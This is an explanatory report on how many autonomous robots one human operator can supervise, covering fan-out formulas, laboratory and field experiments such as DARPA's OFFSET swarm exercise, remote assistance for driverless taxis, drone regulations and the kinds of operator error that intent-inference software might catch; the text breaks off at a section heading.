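# Operator error when one person supervises many robots, and whether automated intent inference can reduce it

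## What does it mean for one person to supervise many robots?

In multi-robot supervision, one person, the operator, directs a group of drones, ground robots or driverless cars that mostly run themselves. The operator sets goals, monitors the group and intervenes when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, a term that also covers the control rooms of power stations and pipelines, where a few people oversee many automatic controllers. Employers use other titles for the operator, such as commander, remote pilot or remote assistant.

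It is often easier to add robots to a fleet than to increase the attention available to supervise them. An operator with forty robots cannot watch each one properly and so misses some events. Operators in a hurry also sometimes give orders that don't do what they intended. Researchers have tried to build software that infers what the operator intends and catches the mistake before the robots act on it. Very few of them have tested the idea with large teams of robots, so there is little evidence that it reduces error.

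### From steering to supervising

The simplest way to run a robot is to steer it by hand. The operator watches a camera feed and controls the robot's every movement with a joystick, so each robot needs one person's full attention.

Under supervisory control, the operator doesn't have to steer the robot continuously. The robot may work on an ongoing task while the operator checks on it occasionally, or it may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. In both cases the robot makes fast corrections itself, such as swerving around a wall, so a delay on the radio link does much less harm than it would if the operator were steering.

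In practice, operators switch between letting robots work by themselves and driving them by hand. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe a display with a coloured tile for each of eight simulated search-and-rescue robots. Green means the robot is working by itself, and yellow means something is wrong, such as the robot being stuck at a corner. The operator selects the yellow tile, drives the robot out by hand (the tile turns white), and then lets the robot work by itself again.

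A request is any order, setting or answer that the operator gives the robots. An operator can make requests one robot at a time with eight robots but not with eighty, so designers have looked for ways to address the robots as a group. One is the play, a prepared group manoeuvre that the operator starts with a single request. For example, the operator asks for a search of a building, and software decides which robot watches the door and which goes upstairs. Sycara and Lewis warn that the messages robots must exchange to assign these roles slow such systems badly as the team grows, although one operator has since run a field exercise with about 100 robots.

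Steering a swarm is different again, because the robots coordinate through local rules. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, reserve the word "swarm" for robots that work this way. Each robot reacts to its own state and its surroundings, including its neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from those reactions rather than from an overall plan. One model they describe comes from the study of animal groups. Each individual moves away from neighbours that are too close, lines up with those at a middle distance and moves towards those further off. Changing the radii of these three zones produces four distinct group patterns, one of which is a ring. An operator who could change a radius would reshape the whole group without addressing any single robot, but may not get the intended pattern, because the result also depends on where the robots started.

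Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep a human operator: a person can notice where the robots' own control falls short, may have information that the robots lack, and can tell them when the mission's goals change. An experiment that Sycara and Lewis report supports at least the first reason. In it, 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. They sometimes selected the robots inside a rectangle and gave that group a command, and at other times placed virtual beacons on the map that influenced any robot nearby. In open terrain, an algorithm written for the task did better than the human operators. As the experimenters added obstacles, walls and hallways, the operators began to outperform the algorithm when they selected groups of robots. Sycara and Lewis do not state the size of the swarm, so the result is weak evidence of how well such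 control works as the number of robots grows.

### Three classes of command effort

According to Sycara and Lewis, how much harder each added robot makes the operator's job depends on the kind of request. They describe this with a notation from computer science, in which O(n) means that the work a procedure requires grows in proportion to n, the size of the problem. Here n is the number of robots and the work is the operator's effort.

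In the first class, O(1), the operator's effort stays constant as robots are added. For example, the operator draws a region on a map and tells the drones to search it. This takes as long for five drones as for five hundred, because the drones divide the area among themselves. The robots need sophisticated software to work this way. Their goals and behaviour are also largely fixed in advance, so the operator can set only the kinds of goal that the designers foresaw.

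In the O(n) class, the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. Examples include setting a separate route for each drone and checking each robot's camera picture for a victim. Because the robots work independently, the operator can attend to them in turn, and an employer can handle a larger fleet by hiring more operators.

The third class, O(>n), covers work in which effort grows faster than the number of robots because the operator has to coordinate them personally. Sycara and Lewis use the example of two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator must have the other robot push the opposite corner to straighten it, then return to the first. Another example is timing the routes of several aircraft so that they attack at the same moment. Adding operators does not obviously help, since they would also have to coordinate with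 each other.

To illustrate how the classes differ, suppose each request takes the operator 20 seconds. Drawing one search area takes 20 seconds whether there are 10 robots or 100. Setting one route per robot takes a little over three minutes for 10 robots and more than half an hour for 100. Settling something between every pair of robots would take 15 minutes for 10 robots, which form 45 pairs, and more than a day for 100, which form 4,950. Real coordination problems seldom involve every pair, and Sycara and Lewis offer their growth curves as a hypothesis about demand, not as measurements. But they judge from earlier experiments that the third class is likely to be extremely difficult even with a few robots.

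The classes apply to individual requests, so a single mission can contain all of them. An operator may send out fifty drones by drawing one rectangle, then have to approve what each drone finds, then have to separate two that block each other. A claim that one person "controls" fifty drones means little unless the reader knows which of these tasks the person was doing.

### What the operator wants and what the operator asks for

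An operator's aim is the outcome they want a request to bring about. Suppose a rescue coordinator wants to find a missing hiker and draws a rectangular search area for twenty drones. The aim is to find the hiker, and the request is the rectangle. If the hiker's last known position has changed to the next valley and the coordinator has not noticed, the drones will search the wrong valley even if they follow the request exactly. A request is mismatched if carrying it out as given would not serve the operator's aim. With constant-effort control, one drawing directs all twenty drones, so one mismatched request can send them all to the wrong place.

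In the study of human performance, situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The coordinator lost this awareness when the new position arrived unnoticed. Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator's limited mental capacity. High workload can reduce situation awareness, because an operator who is busy freeing a stuck drone has less capacity left for reading new reports. But a bored operator with almost nothing to do can also lose track of events.

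Intent inference means using software to estimate an operator's aim from their requests, other actions and context. In the example, the software might detect that a new sighting has come in, that the sighting is outside the rectangle, and that the coordinator's messages are all about the hiker. It could then estimate that the coordinator would rather search elsewhere. Deciding what the software should do with that estimate is a separate, hard problem, because the coordinator may have chosen the rectangle for a good reason that the software can't detect.

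### Who does this work in 2026

The most visible operators of this kind work for driverless taxi companies. They provide remote assistance, which means advising a vehicle from a distance while it continues to drive itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the 70 as "overseeing" the 3,000 and reports that about half work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

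Waymo states that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. The car's software contacts them when it meets an ambiguous situation, an assistant answers, and the software uses or rejects the advice. Futurism divided 3,000 vehicles by 70 people and reported roughly one person per 41 vehicles (the exact quotient is nearer 43), but this ratio does not measure how many cars each assistant watches. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, which presumably includes cars that are charging or under repair, and the 70 people include the Event Response Team, whose members deal with crashes and emergency services.

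Waymo has 70 assistants on duty around the clock, which makes 11,760 hours of work a week. Its cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so there are at most about 106 seconds of assistant time per ride. The time assistants spend on a ride could be far lower, depending on how often the cars ask for help and how long an answer takes. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress advice arrives within seconds on average and the car mostly resolves its question on its own. How often the cars ask is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to say. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the 70 assistants are rushed or mostly waiting.

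The fleet has also grown since. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in late November. Dividing that number by the 70 from February would mix figures from two different dates.

Companies also differ in how much they let remote staff drive a car rather than advise it. Tesla told the senator's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo allows only its Event Response Team to move a stopped car, at 2 miles per hour, and as of February the team had done so only in training. Advice alone can also be dangerous. A Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

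In the US, section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations forbids anyone to fly more than one drone at the same time, or to act as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one (quoted in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this rule and has done so for drone delivery companies. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, valid until July 2027, allows one remote pilot up to 10 drones. An earlier waiver for Wing, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2023), allowed up to 50 and expired in May 2025.

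Neither number applies to parcel delivery over a suburb. Wing's waiver allowed flights only during the day and only over sparsely populated or restricted land. Zipline's applies only in areas closed to outsiders, and it forbids carrying other people's goods for pay. Both require preplanned routes that the drones follow automatically, and at least one visual observer. Because the observer also keeps watch, ten drones per pilot means fewer than ten for each person watching them.

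Paid drone delivery beyond the pilot's sight requires an air carrier certificate and an exemption or waiver, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. That guidance gives no number of drones per pilot, so any limit is presumably set in each company's approvals. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. According to an FAA fact sheet, "flight coordinators" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, without needing a pilot's certificate. The White House has been reviewing the final text since July, and the legal deadline is 7 December 2026. The rule was still not out on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

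Ukraine is short of people, so it is building autonomy into its military drones and ground robots to let one operator run several at once. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported in August that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has a single operator run a whole raid of five bombers. That is far fewer than Wing's 50 drones per pilot, but Wing's drones flew fixed routes and were not under fire.

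The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, from their own cockpits, and hopes to bring the first into service around the end of the decade. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" already overwhelms operators. He said of the future connected force, "I think we risk drowning people in the data." He wants the pilot's decisions to be simple, however complex the machinery behind them. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, that means keeping the pilot out of the third class, since they give a coordinated attack as an example of that class and these pilots will also be flying their own aircraft. Planners have previously proposed three to eight drones per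 crewed fighter, but Trevithick writes that it is not entirely clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

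## How many robots can one person supervise?

The number of robots one person can keep usefully busy, called fan-out, depends mainly on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring one robot back to acceptable work. The simplest estimate of fan-out uses only these two times.

### The basic estimate

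Suppose a ground robot searches a building for 60 seconds before it gets stuck or runs out of instructions, and the operator needs 10 seconds to set it going again. The robot repeats a 70-second cycle, and the operator is busy with it for 10 of those seconds. The other 60 seconds are enough to attend to six more robots. The operator deals with robots 1 to 7 in order and gets back to robot 1 just as it needs attention again. Fan-out is therefore 7, and the general formula is:

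fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy and defines "robot attention demand" as the share of the operator's attention that goes into instructing one robot. In the example that share is one-seventh, so fan-out, its inverse, is seven. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) approach the same question from the operator's side in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, asking how much free time a robot's autonomy and interface leave for other robots.

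The result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable work. If an employer doesn't mind a stuck robot standing still for a minute, the neglect time in the example becomes 120 seconds and fan-out rises to 13, although neither the robots nor the operator has improved.

The formula also assumes the operator never rests. With seven robots, the operator is busy every second of the cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, five robots would already put the operator above 70%.

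### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell's main objection is that the basic estimate ignores wait time, which is how long a robot that needs attention goes without it. They identify three sources:

- **The interaction itself.** A drone heading for a newly discovered threat keeps flying towards it while the operator works out a detour. Cummings and Mitchell include this delay in interaction time, so it does not appear in the formula again.
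- **Queues.** People solve complex problems one at a time. If two drones need a new route at once, one of them waits until the operator has finished with the other.
- **Late noticing.** The operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that the drone needs anything. This can last from seconds to minutes.

They add the waits from queues and late noticing to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

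If each robot in the example waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from 7 to 3, because 60 ÷ (10 + 20) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell count this time against the operator's capacity, even though a waiting robot takes up none of the operator's attention, because the robot should have been getting help. If waiting did no harm, each robot's cycle would last 90 seconds and the operator could attend to nine robots, but each robot would spend 20 of every 90 seconds in trouble. They offer the limit that includes waiting time as a more conservative upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

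Under the new formula, faster controls help little when the operator is slow to notice problems. Halving the interaction time from 10 seconds to 5 raises the basic estimate of fan-out from 7 to 13, but with a 20-second wait it raises fan-out only from 3 to 3.4. Cutting the wait to 5 seconds instead raises fan-out from 3 to 5, as much as doubling the robots' neglect time would.

### Why waits grow with the team

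Real robots get stuck at irregular moments, so they sometimes have to queue for the operator, whereas seven robots on a perfectly regular schedule never would. In a textbook queueing calculation, neglect time and interaction time vary at random (with an exponential distribution) around averages of 60 and 10 seconds. The average wait in the queue is then about 3 seconds with three robots, 8 with five, 16 with seven and 51 with twelve.

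Estimating the team size with the formula requires a wait time, but the wait time depends on the team size. In this example, four robots queue for about 5 seconds each, and the formula gives a limit of 4.9 robots. Five robots queue for about 8 seconds each, and the limit falls to 4.3, which is too few for a team of five. Queues therefore cut the team from seven to four, even if the operator notices every problem immediately.

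Operators are also likely to notice problems later as the number of robots grows. An operator who looks at each robot for two seconds in turn can check 5 robots in 10 seconds, but needs 100 seconds to check 50. A robot that gets stuck just after its turn could go unnoticed for most of those 100 seconds unless an alarm sounds.

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that average neglect time and interaction time are too coarse to predict much of what vehicles do. Their model uses probabilities for how a vehicle behaves with and without attention, and lets these change during the mission. It also includes switching time, the gap between finishing with one vehicle and starting on the next. Operators spend part of that gap getting their bearings and part watching. Crandall and colleagues do not separate the two, because that would require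 knowing what the operator intended.

### Measuring the waits

Cummings and Mitchell measured wait times in an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew preplanned routes, and the operator changed the plans when threats appeared or schedules slipped. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13.

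The participants used four versions of the planning display, with three people on each. One was a table of times and another was a graphical timeline. A third marked upcoming busy periods on the timeline and suggested schedule changes. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

The waits averaged 81.5 seconds for interaction, 35.0 for queues and 263.7 for late noticing. Late noticing accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. The people who were given suggested schedule changes struggled most, because they spent their time trying to perfect the timetable and lost track of the aircraft. By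 the new estimate, they were not effectively controlling their four aircraft.

Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays could easily come from differences between the people. Cummings and Mitchell also measured late noticing indirectly. They recorded it whenever an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so an operator silently thinking about the problem would count as unaware of it. But late noticing was by far the largest source of delay, so it probably mattered even if the measure is somewhat too high.

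### When robots depend on one another

Both formulas assume that one robot's need for attention does not depend on what the others are doing. This assumption fails for two robots pushing a box. How long the operator can ignore one robot depends on when the other last pushed, so neither has an independent neglect time to put into the formula. Lewis and Sycara, in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, warn that an operator who attends to cooperating robots in turn must plan several joint actions ahead and is likely to make errors of prediction and timing.

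Robots with separate jobs can still get in each other's way. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes how vehicles that block one another delay the mission and drain their batteries, especially those of drones. Adding a robot can therefore shorten the neglect time of the others, but the formulas treat it as fixed.

When a swarm coordinates through local rules, the operator sometimes does better by leaving the robots alone for longer. The swarm needs time to settle after a command, and sending a new one too early can split the swarm into separate groups.

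### Experiments with 4, 8 and 12 robots

*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) tested how search performance changes with the number of robots. Forty-five people, in three groups of 15, each worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots in a realistic simulation of a damaged building.

One group did the whole job, which meant setting waypoints for the robots, watching the camera pictures and marking victims on a map. A second group only explored, covering as much ground as possible. In the third group, the robots followed recorded routes, so people only had to aim the cameras and mark victims, and could pause a robot while they did so.

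People doing the whole job performed better with eight robots than with four or twelve. Their workload rose with each increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. Lee and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control. The experiment tested only three team sizes, so it can't show exactly where performance peaked. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) had reported the same rise and fall in performance a year earlier in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*. The two research teams overlap and may have used some of the same data, so the matching results may not be independent confirmation.

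Adding four robots, for a total of twelve, made the whole team less effective. The basic formula instead predicts that robots beyond the limit will stand idle and total performance will level off. Extra switching and late noticing could explain the fall, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, compared the groups to find which part of the job limited performance. With 12 robots, people doing the whole job found only half as many victims as people whose robots followed the recorded routes, but they covered about as much ground as people who only explored. Wang and colleagues conclude that navigation was the limit, and that designers should automate it first and leave people to recognise the victims.

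Lewis and Sycara report that people marked victims less accurately as the number of robots grew, whether they drove the robots themselves or automation did. To mark a victim, the operator must work out where the robot is, which way its camera is pointing and how the picture matches the map. People who didn't drive were more accurate overall, so automating the driving seems to have improved this part of their situation awareness.

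In a follow-up, 60 pairs of operators each controlled 24 robots, either splitting them 12 and 12 or sharing all 24. Pairs with automatic route planning found more victims and marked them more accurately than pairs who planned routes by hand, although both covered a similar area. Timing data suggested that the pairs with automatic planning were slightly less aware of where the robots were and which way they faced. With good automatic navigation, 12 robots per person was workable for this task. The experiment didn't test larger robot teams, so it doesn't show what the new limit is.

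### When the team changes size

Laboratory studies usually keep the team the same size throughout a task, but in the field robots break down, run out of battery or join from elsewhere. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined changes in team size in two online studies, with 16 and 18 people.

The participants watched 7-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone disappeared, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The first study used swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two between clips. The second used 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

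After small increases in swarm size, people rated their workload as equal to or lower than when the swarm had been that size all along. After small decreases, they rated it as equal or higher. Accuracy hardly changed. Hunt and colleagues conclude that gradual growth "eases in" an operator, while a small reduction leaves a "workload residue". When the swarm changed by eight drones, the workload differences were disappearing, but accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease. They suggest that a large change shocks the operator into a mental reset.

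The results for small changes may have a simpler explanation. People who give a rating every few seconds may stay close to their previous answer, which would pull the next rating down after a smaller swarm and up after a larger one. The data fit this pattern. The large-change result also fits poorly with the hypothesis that Hunt and colleagues tested. They predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level and found that the differences shrank, but still counted the prediction as supported.

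Hunt and colleagues advise adding robots gradually and using larger changes to clear the residue. Evidence from 34 people watching short clips is too thin to support that advice. No participant in either study gave a robot an order, and software can do most of this kind of monitoring, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge. The drop in accuracy after large increases is a more useful warning, because it suggests that operators may miss events just after many robots join.

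### The OFFSET field exercise

The best field evidence with large teams of robots comes from a military exercise in November 2021. It was the last exercise in OFFSET, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to develop very large swarms for use in cities. Two groups of contractors brought small drones and wheeled robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. The town was about 300 metres across and had around 45 buildings.

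In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the CCAST team, which Raytheon BBN led. The team had planned for at least 250 real vehicles but arrived with 183 (139 drones and 44 ground robots). It also added simulated vehicles to the missions. Two people took turns as commander, the exercise's term for the operator. Both had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. Adams and colleagues collected workload data in 12 shifts, five from one commander and seven from the other.

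The commander could not see the vehicles directly, but wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander worked mainly with plays, which the team called tactics. A typical play was an order for the swarm to survey a building, and software picked suitable vehicles nearby. Before each mission the team linked several plays into a plan, which the commander could start in stages. The vehicles then found their own routes and looked for printed markers that stood for enemies, bombs, medics and intelligence.

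#### How Adams and colleagues estimated workload

The system divided workload into five parts: thinking, speaking, listening, seeing and physical effort. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks used most of these signals to estimate the parts, and the system combined the estimates every five seconds into a score out of 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less counted as underload.

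Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload and none indicated underload. That is about 31 minutes of overload in 17 hours. The published figure of 3.2% comes from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. In the busiest period, 35 minutes when important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) indicated overload.

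Large parts of the score were not measured directly. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a fixed average for visual workload, although seeing was probably a large part of the job. They did the same for speech in shifts without usable recordings. The noise meter kept failing, and they filled the gaps with random values from the good readings. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort. The networks and thresholds came from a laboratory task where one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. Some of these problems could hide overload and others exaggerate it, so the score is better evidence of when workload rose and fell than of the exact time spent in overload.

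#### Overload did not follow the number of vehicles

The table shows five of the shifts in Adams and colleagues' data.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 1 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | about 90 real, plus simulated | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
| 16th, 10:00 (visitors) | 2 | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
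| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | up to 125 simulated, later 81 real and 30 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18th, 13:30 | 1, sharing command with 2 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 |

Commander 1 was in overload far more often with 26 simulated vehicles than with about 90 real ones. The shifts are hard to compare exactly because they are missing different data, but the number of vehicles clearly doesn't explain the results. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on the 17th, at a time when hardly anything was flying. The radio network had failed, and commander 2 was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles while the team restarted the system.

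The commanders' accounts suggest a better explanation. Both said that choosing individual vehicles for a job raised their workload. Commander 1 felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose and every order needed a hand-picked list. In one shift the commander had to pick simulated drones out of a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a wrong choice could endanger people nearby. Picking by hand made the effort of giving an order grow with the number of robots, instead of staying constant.

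#### What success meant

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" They report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. They measured the commanders' workload, stress and fatigue, but did not count missed events or wrong orders, or compare the results with those of a smaller swarm or a larger crew.

For the visitors, success meant launching every working vehicle at once and keeping the swarm as active as possible for half an hour. In 35 minutes the commander launched 74 of the 91 real vehicles, many of them more than once. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated, though not necessarily all at the same time.

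The commander also had a lot of help supervising the swarm. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed the commander's orders to the vehicles. A colleague often told the commander which plan or play to start.

The other team, from Northrop Grumman, had even more vehicles in use at once, with 174 under "a single operator", according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). A separate commander decided what the swarm should do, the operator entered the orders, an engineer looked after the vehicles' condition, and a field officer and eight or nine others worked on the ground. In one example, the operator launched all available vehicles with nine plays. The ground robots couldn't navigate precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly did only the first phase of the mission, reconnaissance. Hardware faults and missing automation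 sometimes left the operator with no useful orders to give, and vehicles stood idle.

### How one person can have 100 robots and a fan-out of 3

The basic formula counts robots that the operator attends to one at a time, but the OFFSET commanders mostly dealt with groups. On the visitors' day, the opening plan had eight plays for 91 vehicles, so the commander at first had eight jobs to follow, each with about 11 vehicles.

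Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to send a group of 30 drones to survey some buildings. The drones work for 10 minutes (600 seconds), then wait four and a half minutes (270 seconds) for their next order. Counted in groups, the operator's fan-out is 600 ÷ (30 + 270) + 1 = 3, but those three groups contain 90 drones.

Fan-out also counts only robots that are usefully busy, while the OFFSET totals include vehicles that were blocked, idle or waiting for a battery at some point in the shift. Neglecting an OFFSET vehicle did little harm, because a drone that finished its job flew back and landed, and a ground robot stayed where it was until someone needed it. Twelve robots were too many in the search experiment partly because people had to drive them and watch their cameras, whereas the OFFSET vehicles drove themselves and recognised the printed markers without help. Recognising real people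 or bombs would be harder, and Adams and colleagues expect that mistakes could add to the commander's workload.

Grouping helps only while the operator can treat each group as a single unit. When the software assigns the wrong vehicles, or one drone blocks the rest, the operator has to deal with individual robots again, and the lower limit for supervising individual robots applies. An employer that plans for 90 drones per person based on the group estimate may find that the person can handle only a few when several need separate attention at once.

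Real fleets vary widely in how many robots each person handles. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* cites a survey of existing systems in which the Predator drone had the fewest robots per person, with three or more people for a single aircraft. Outsiders can't calculate the fan-out for driverless taxi companies' remote assistants because the companies don't disclose how often their cars request help.

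## What mistakes do operators make?

An operator with too many robots will miss some events, but operators also make mistakes when they have plenty of time. The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sorted human errors by whether the fault lies in the plan or in the action, and researchers still often start with their terms.

A slip is a wrong action made while carrying out a correct plan. The rescue coordinator means to draw the search area for twenty drones over the eastern valley, but clicks in the wrong place and draws it over the western one. A lapse is a forgotten step. The coordinator draws the search area correctly, but then answers a radio call and forgets to press the button that sends the search area to the drones. A mistake, in Reason's narrow sense, is a wrong plan that the person carries out correctly. The coordinator deliberately draws the search area over the western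 valley, relying on an old report of the hiker's location without having read the newer one.

The slip and the mistake produce the same rectangle on the map, so software that receives only the rectangle can't distinguish them. A coordinator who looks again will probably spot a slip at once, but one who made the mistake of working from an old report will confirm the order, because the rectangle is exactly where they wanted it.

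### Missed events and mode errors

Sometimes the operator makes no request because they don't notice that something needs a response. Such delays in noticing caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, in which 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft.

A drone show in Melbourne in 2023 failed because the pilot missed a wind speed reading. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB (2025), found that the swarm of 500 drones met winds above its published limit shortly after launch. The pilot's computer displayed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know that, and the software could not sound an alert. The pilot let the swarm fly on towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit. While several drones were holding position, the computer lost contact with almost 400. 427 drones ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236 of them.

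According to the ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*, the company had no system to ensure that all its pilots could use every feature of the software. The company now requires two approved pilots at every show and a wind test with individual drones beforehand.

Software could have caught this error without any information about the pilot's aim, by comparing the wind speed, which the computer had, with the published limit. Other missed events are harder to detect. If a drone has been circling for a minute, the operator may have overlooked it or decided to leave it there, and the software would need some evidence to tell which. Cummings and Mitchell had the same difficulty when they counted every unanswered problem as unnoticed.

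Norman also described the mode error, in which a person does something that would be right if the system were in a different mode. An operator using the display with coloured tiles that Sycara and Lewis describe might drive a stuck robot clear by hand, turn to the next one and forget to switch the first back to working by itself. The operator believes that the robot is searching, but it won't move without joystick input. The software always has a record of each robot's mode, so detecting the error requires evidence of which mode the operator thinks the robot is in. Half a minute without joystick input to a robot under manual control would strongly suggest that the operator thinks it is working by itself.

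Rates for each kind of error are hard to find. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the two OFFSET commanders but did not count their wrong orders. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work for the claim that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. "Contribute" is a broad term, and the claim doesn't include how many requests the operators got right, so it can't be used to estimate how often a typical request goes wrong.

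### Needless interventions

An operator can also do harm by helping a robot that would have managed alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people each watch one simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded runs, each of which included a planned failure, such as getting stuck at a dead end. Participants could step in once per tunnel system by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared how much ground the robot covered with and without that help.

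The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and the 5 experienced operators. Novices' help made no statistically significant difference to how much ground the robot covered, while help from either of the other groups increased it. Novices and people with some knowledge of robotics often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction, and in one tunnel system they sent it into a narrow passage without realising that it would struggle there.

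In another tunnel system, the robot did better alone than with help. Its planned failure came late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people recognised and corrected this. One experienced operator also intervened needlessly, and admitted that the robot would probably have sorted itself out if given more time.

These differences are less certain than the statistics suggest. The analysis treats the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, but they came from 27 people, and the results for the robot alone appear to come from a single run in each tunnel system. People who know they have only one chance to help may also time it differently from operators on a real job.

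Software could not have relied on the participants' own confidence to find the bad interventions. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, while those with intermediate experience averaged only 4.2. Software needs to compare a forecast of how the robot would do if left alone with a forecast of how it would do with the help. Jiang and colleagues could make that comparison because they had a simulator and a map of the tunnels. A robot exploring a real collapsed mine has no finished map, and its run cannot be repeated.

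Robinson and colleagues compared searches by real robots with and without operator control. Two expert operators took part in 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course, most with three ground robots and some with four. In half of the missions, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them by hand. In the other half, the robots explored by themselves and the operator only confirmed the objects they detected. The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could control the robots and 81 when the robots explored by themselves. They also covered about 11% more ground with operator control.

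Interventions helped most when the robots were stuck. In one mission, an obstacle narrowed the way to part of the course. The robots alone failed to get past it, but an operator got the team through. On another course, the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with an operator.

Taking control also seemed to slow the operators' review of detections. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they were also directing robots, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. After looking, they took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. But when operators were directing robots, they could also correct an object's type or position before submitting it, which takes time and raises the score. In the missions without control, they could only accept or reject detections. Each operator also did the mission with control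 first, so they may have remembered where the objects were when they did the one without it. The experiment is better evidence that experts' interventions help overall than of how much they slow the review of detections.

### Where a mismatched request goes wrong

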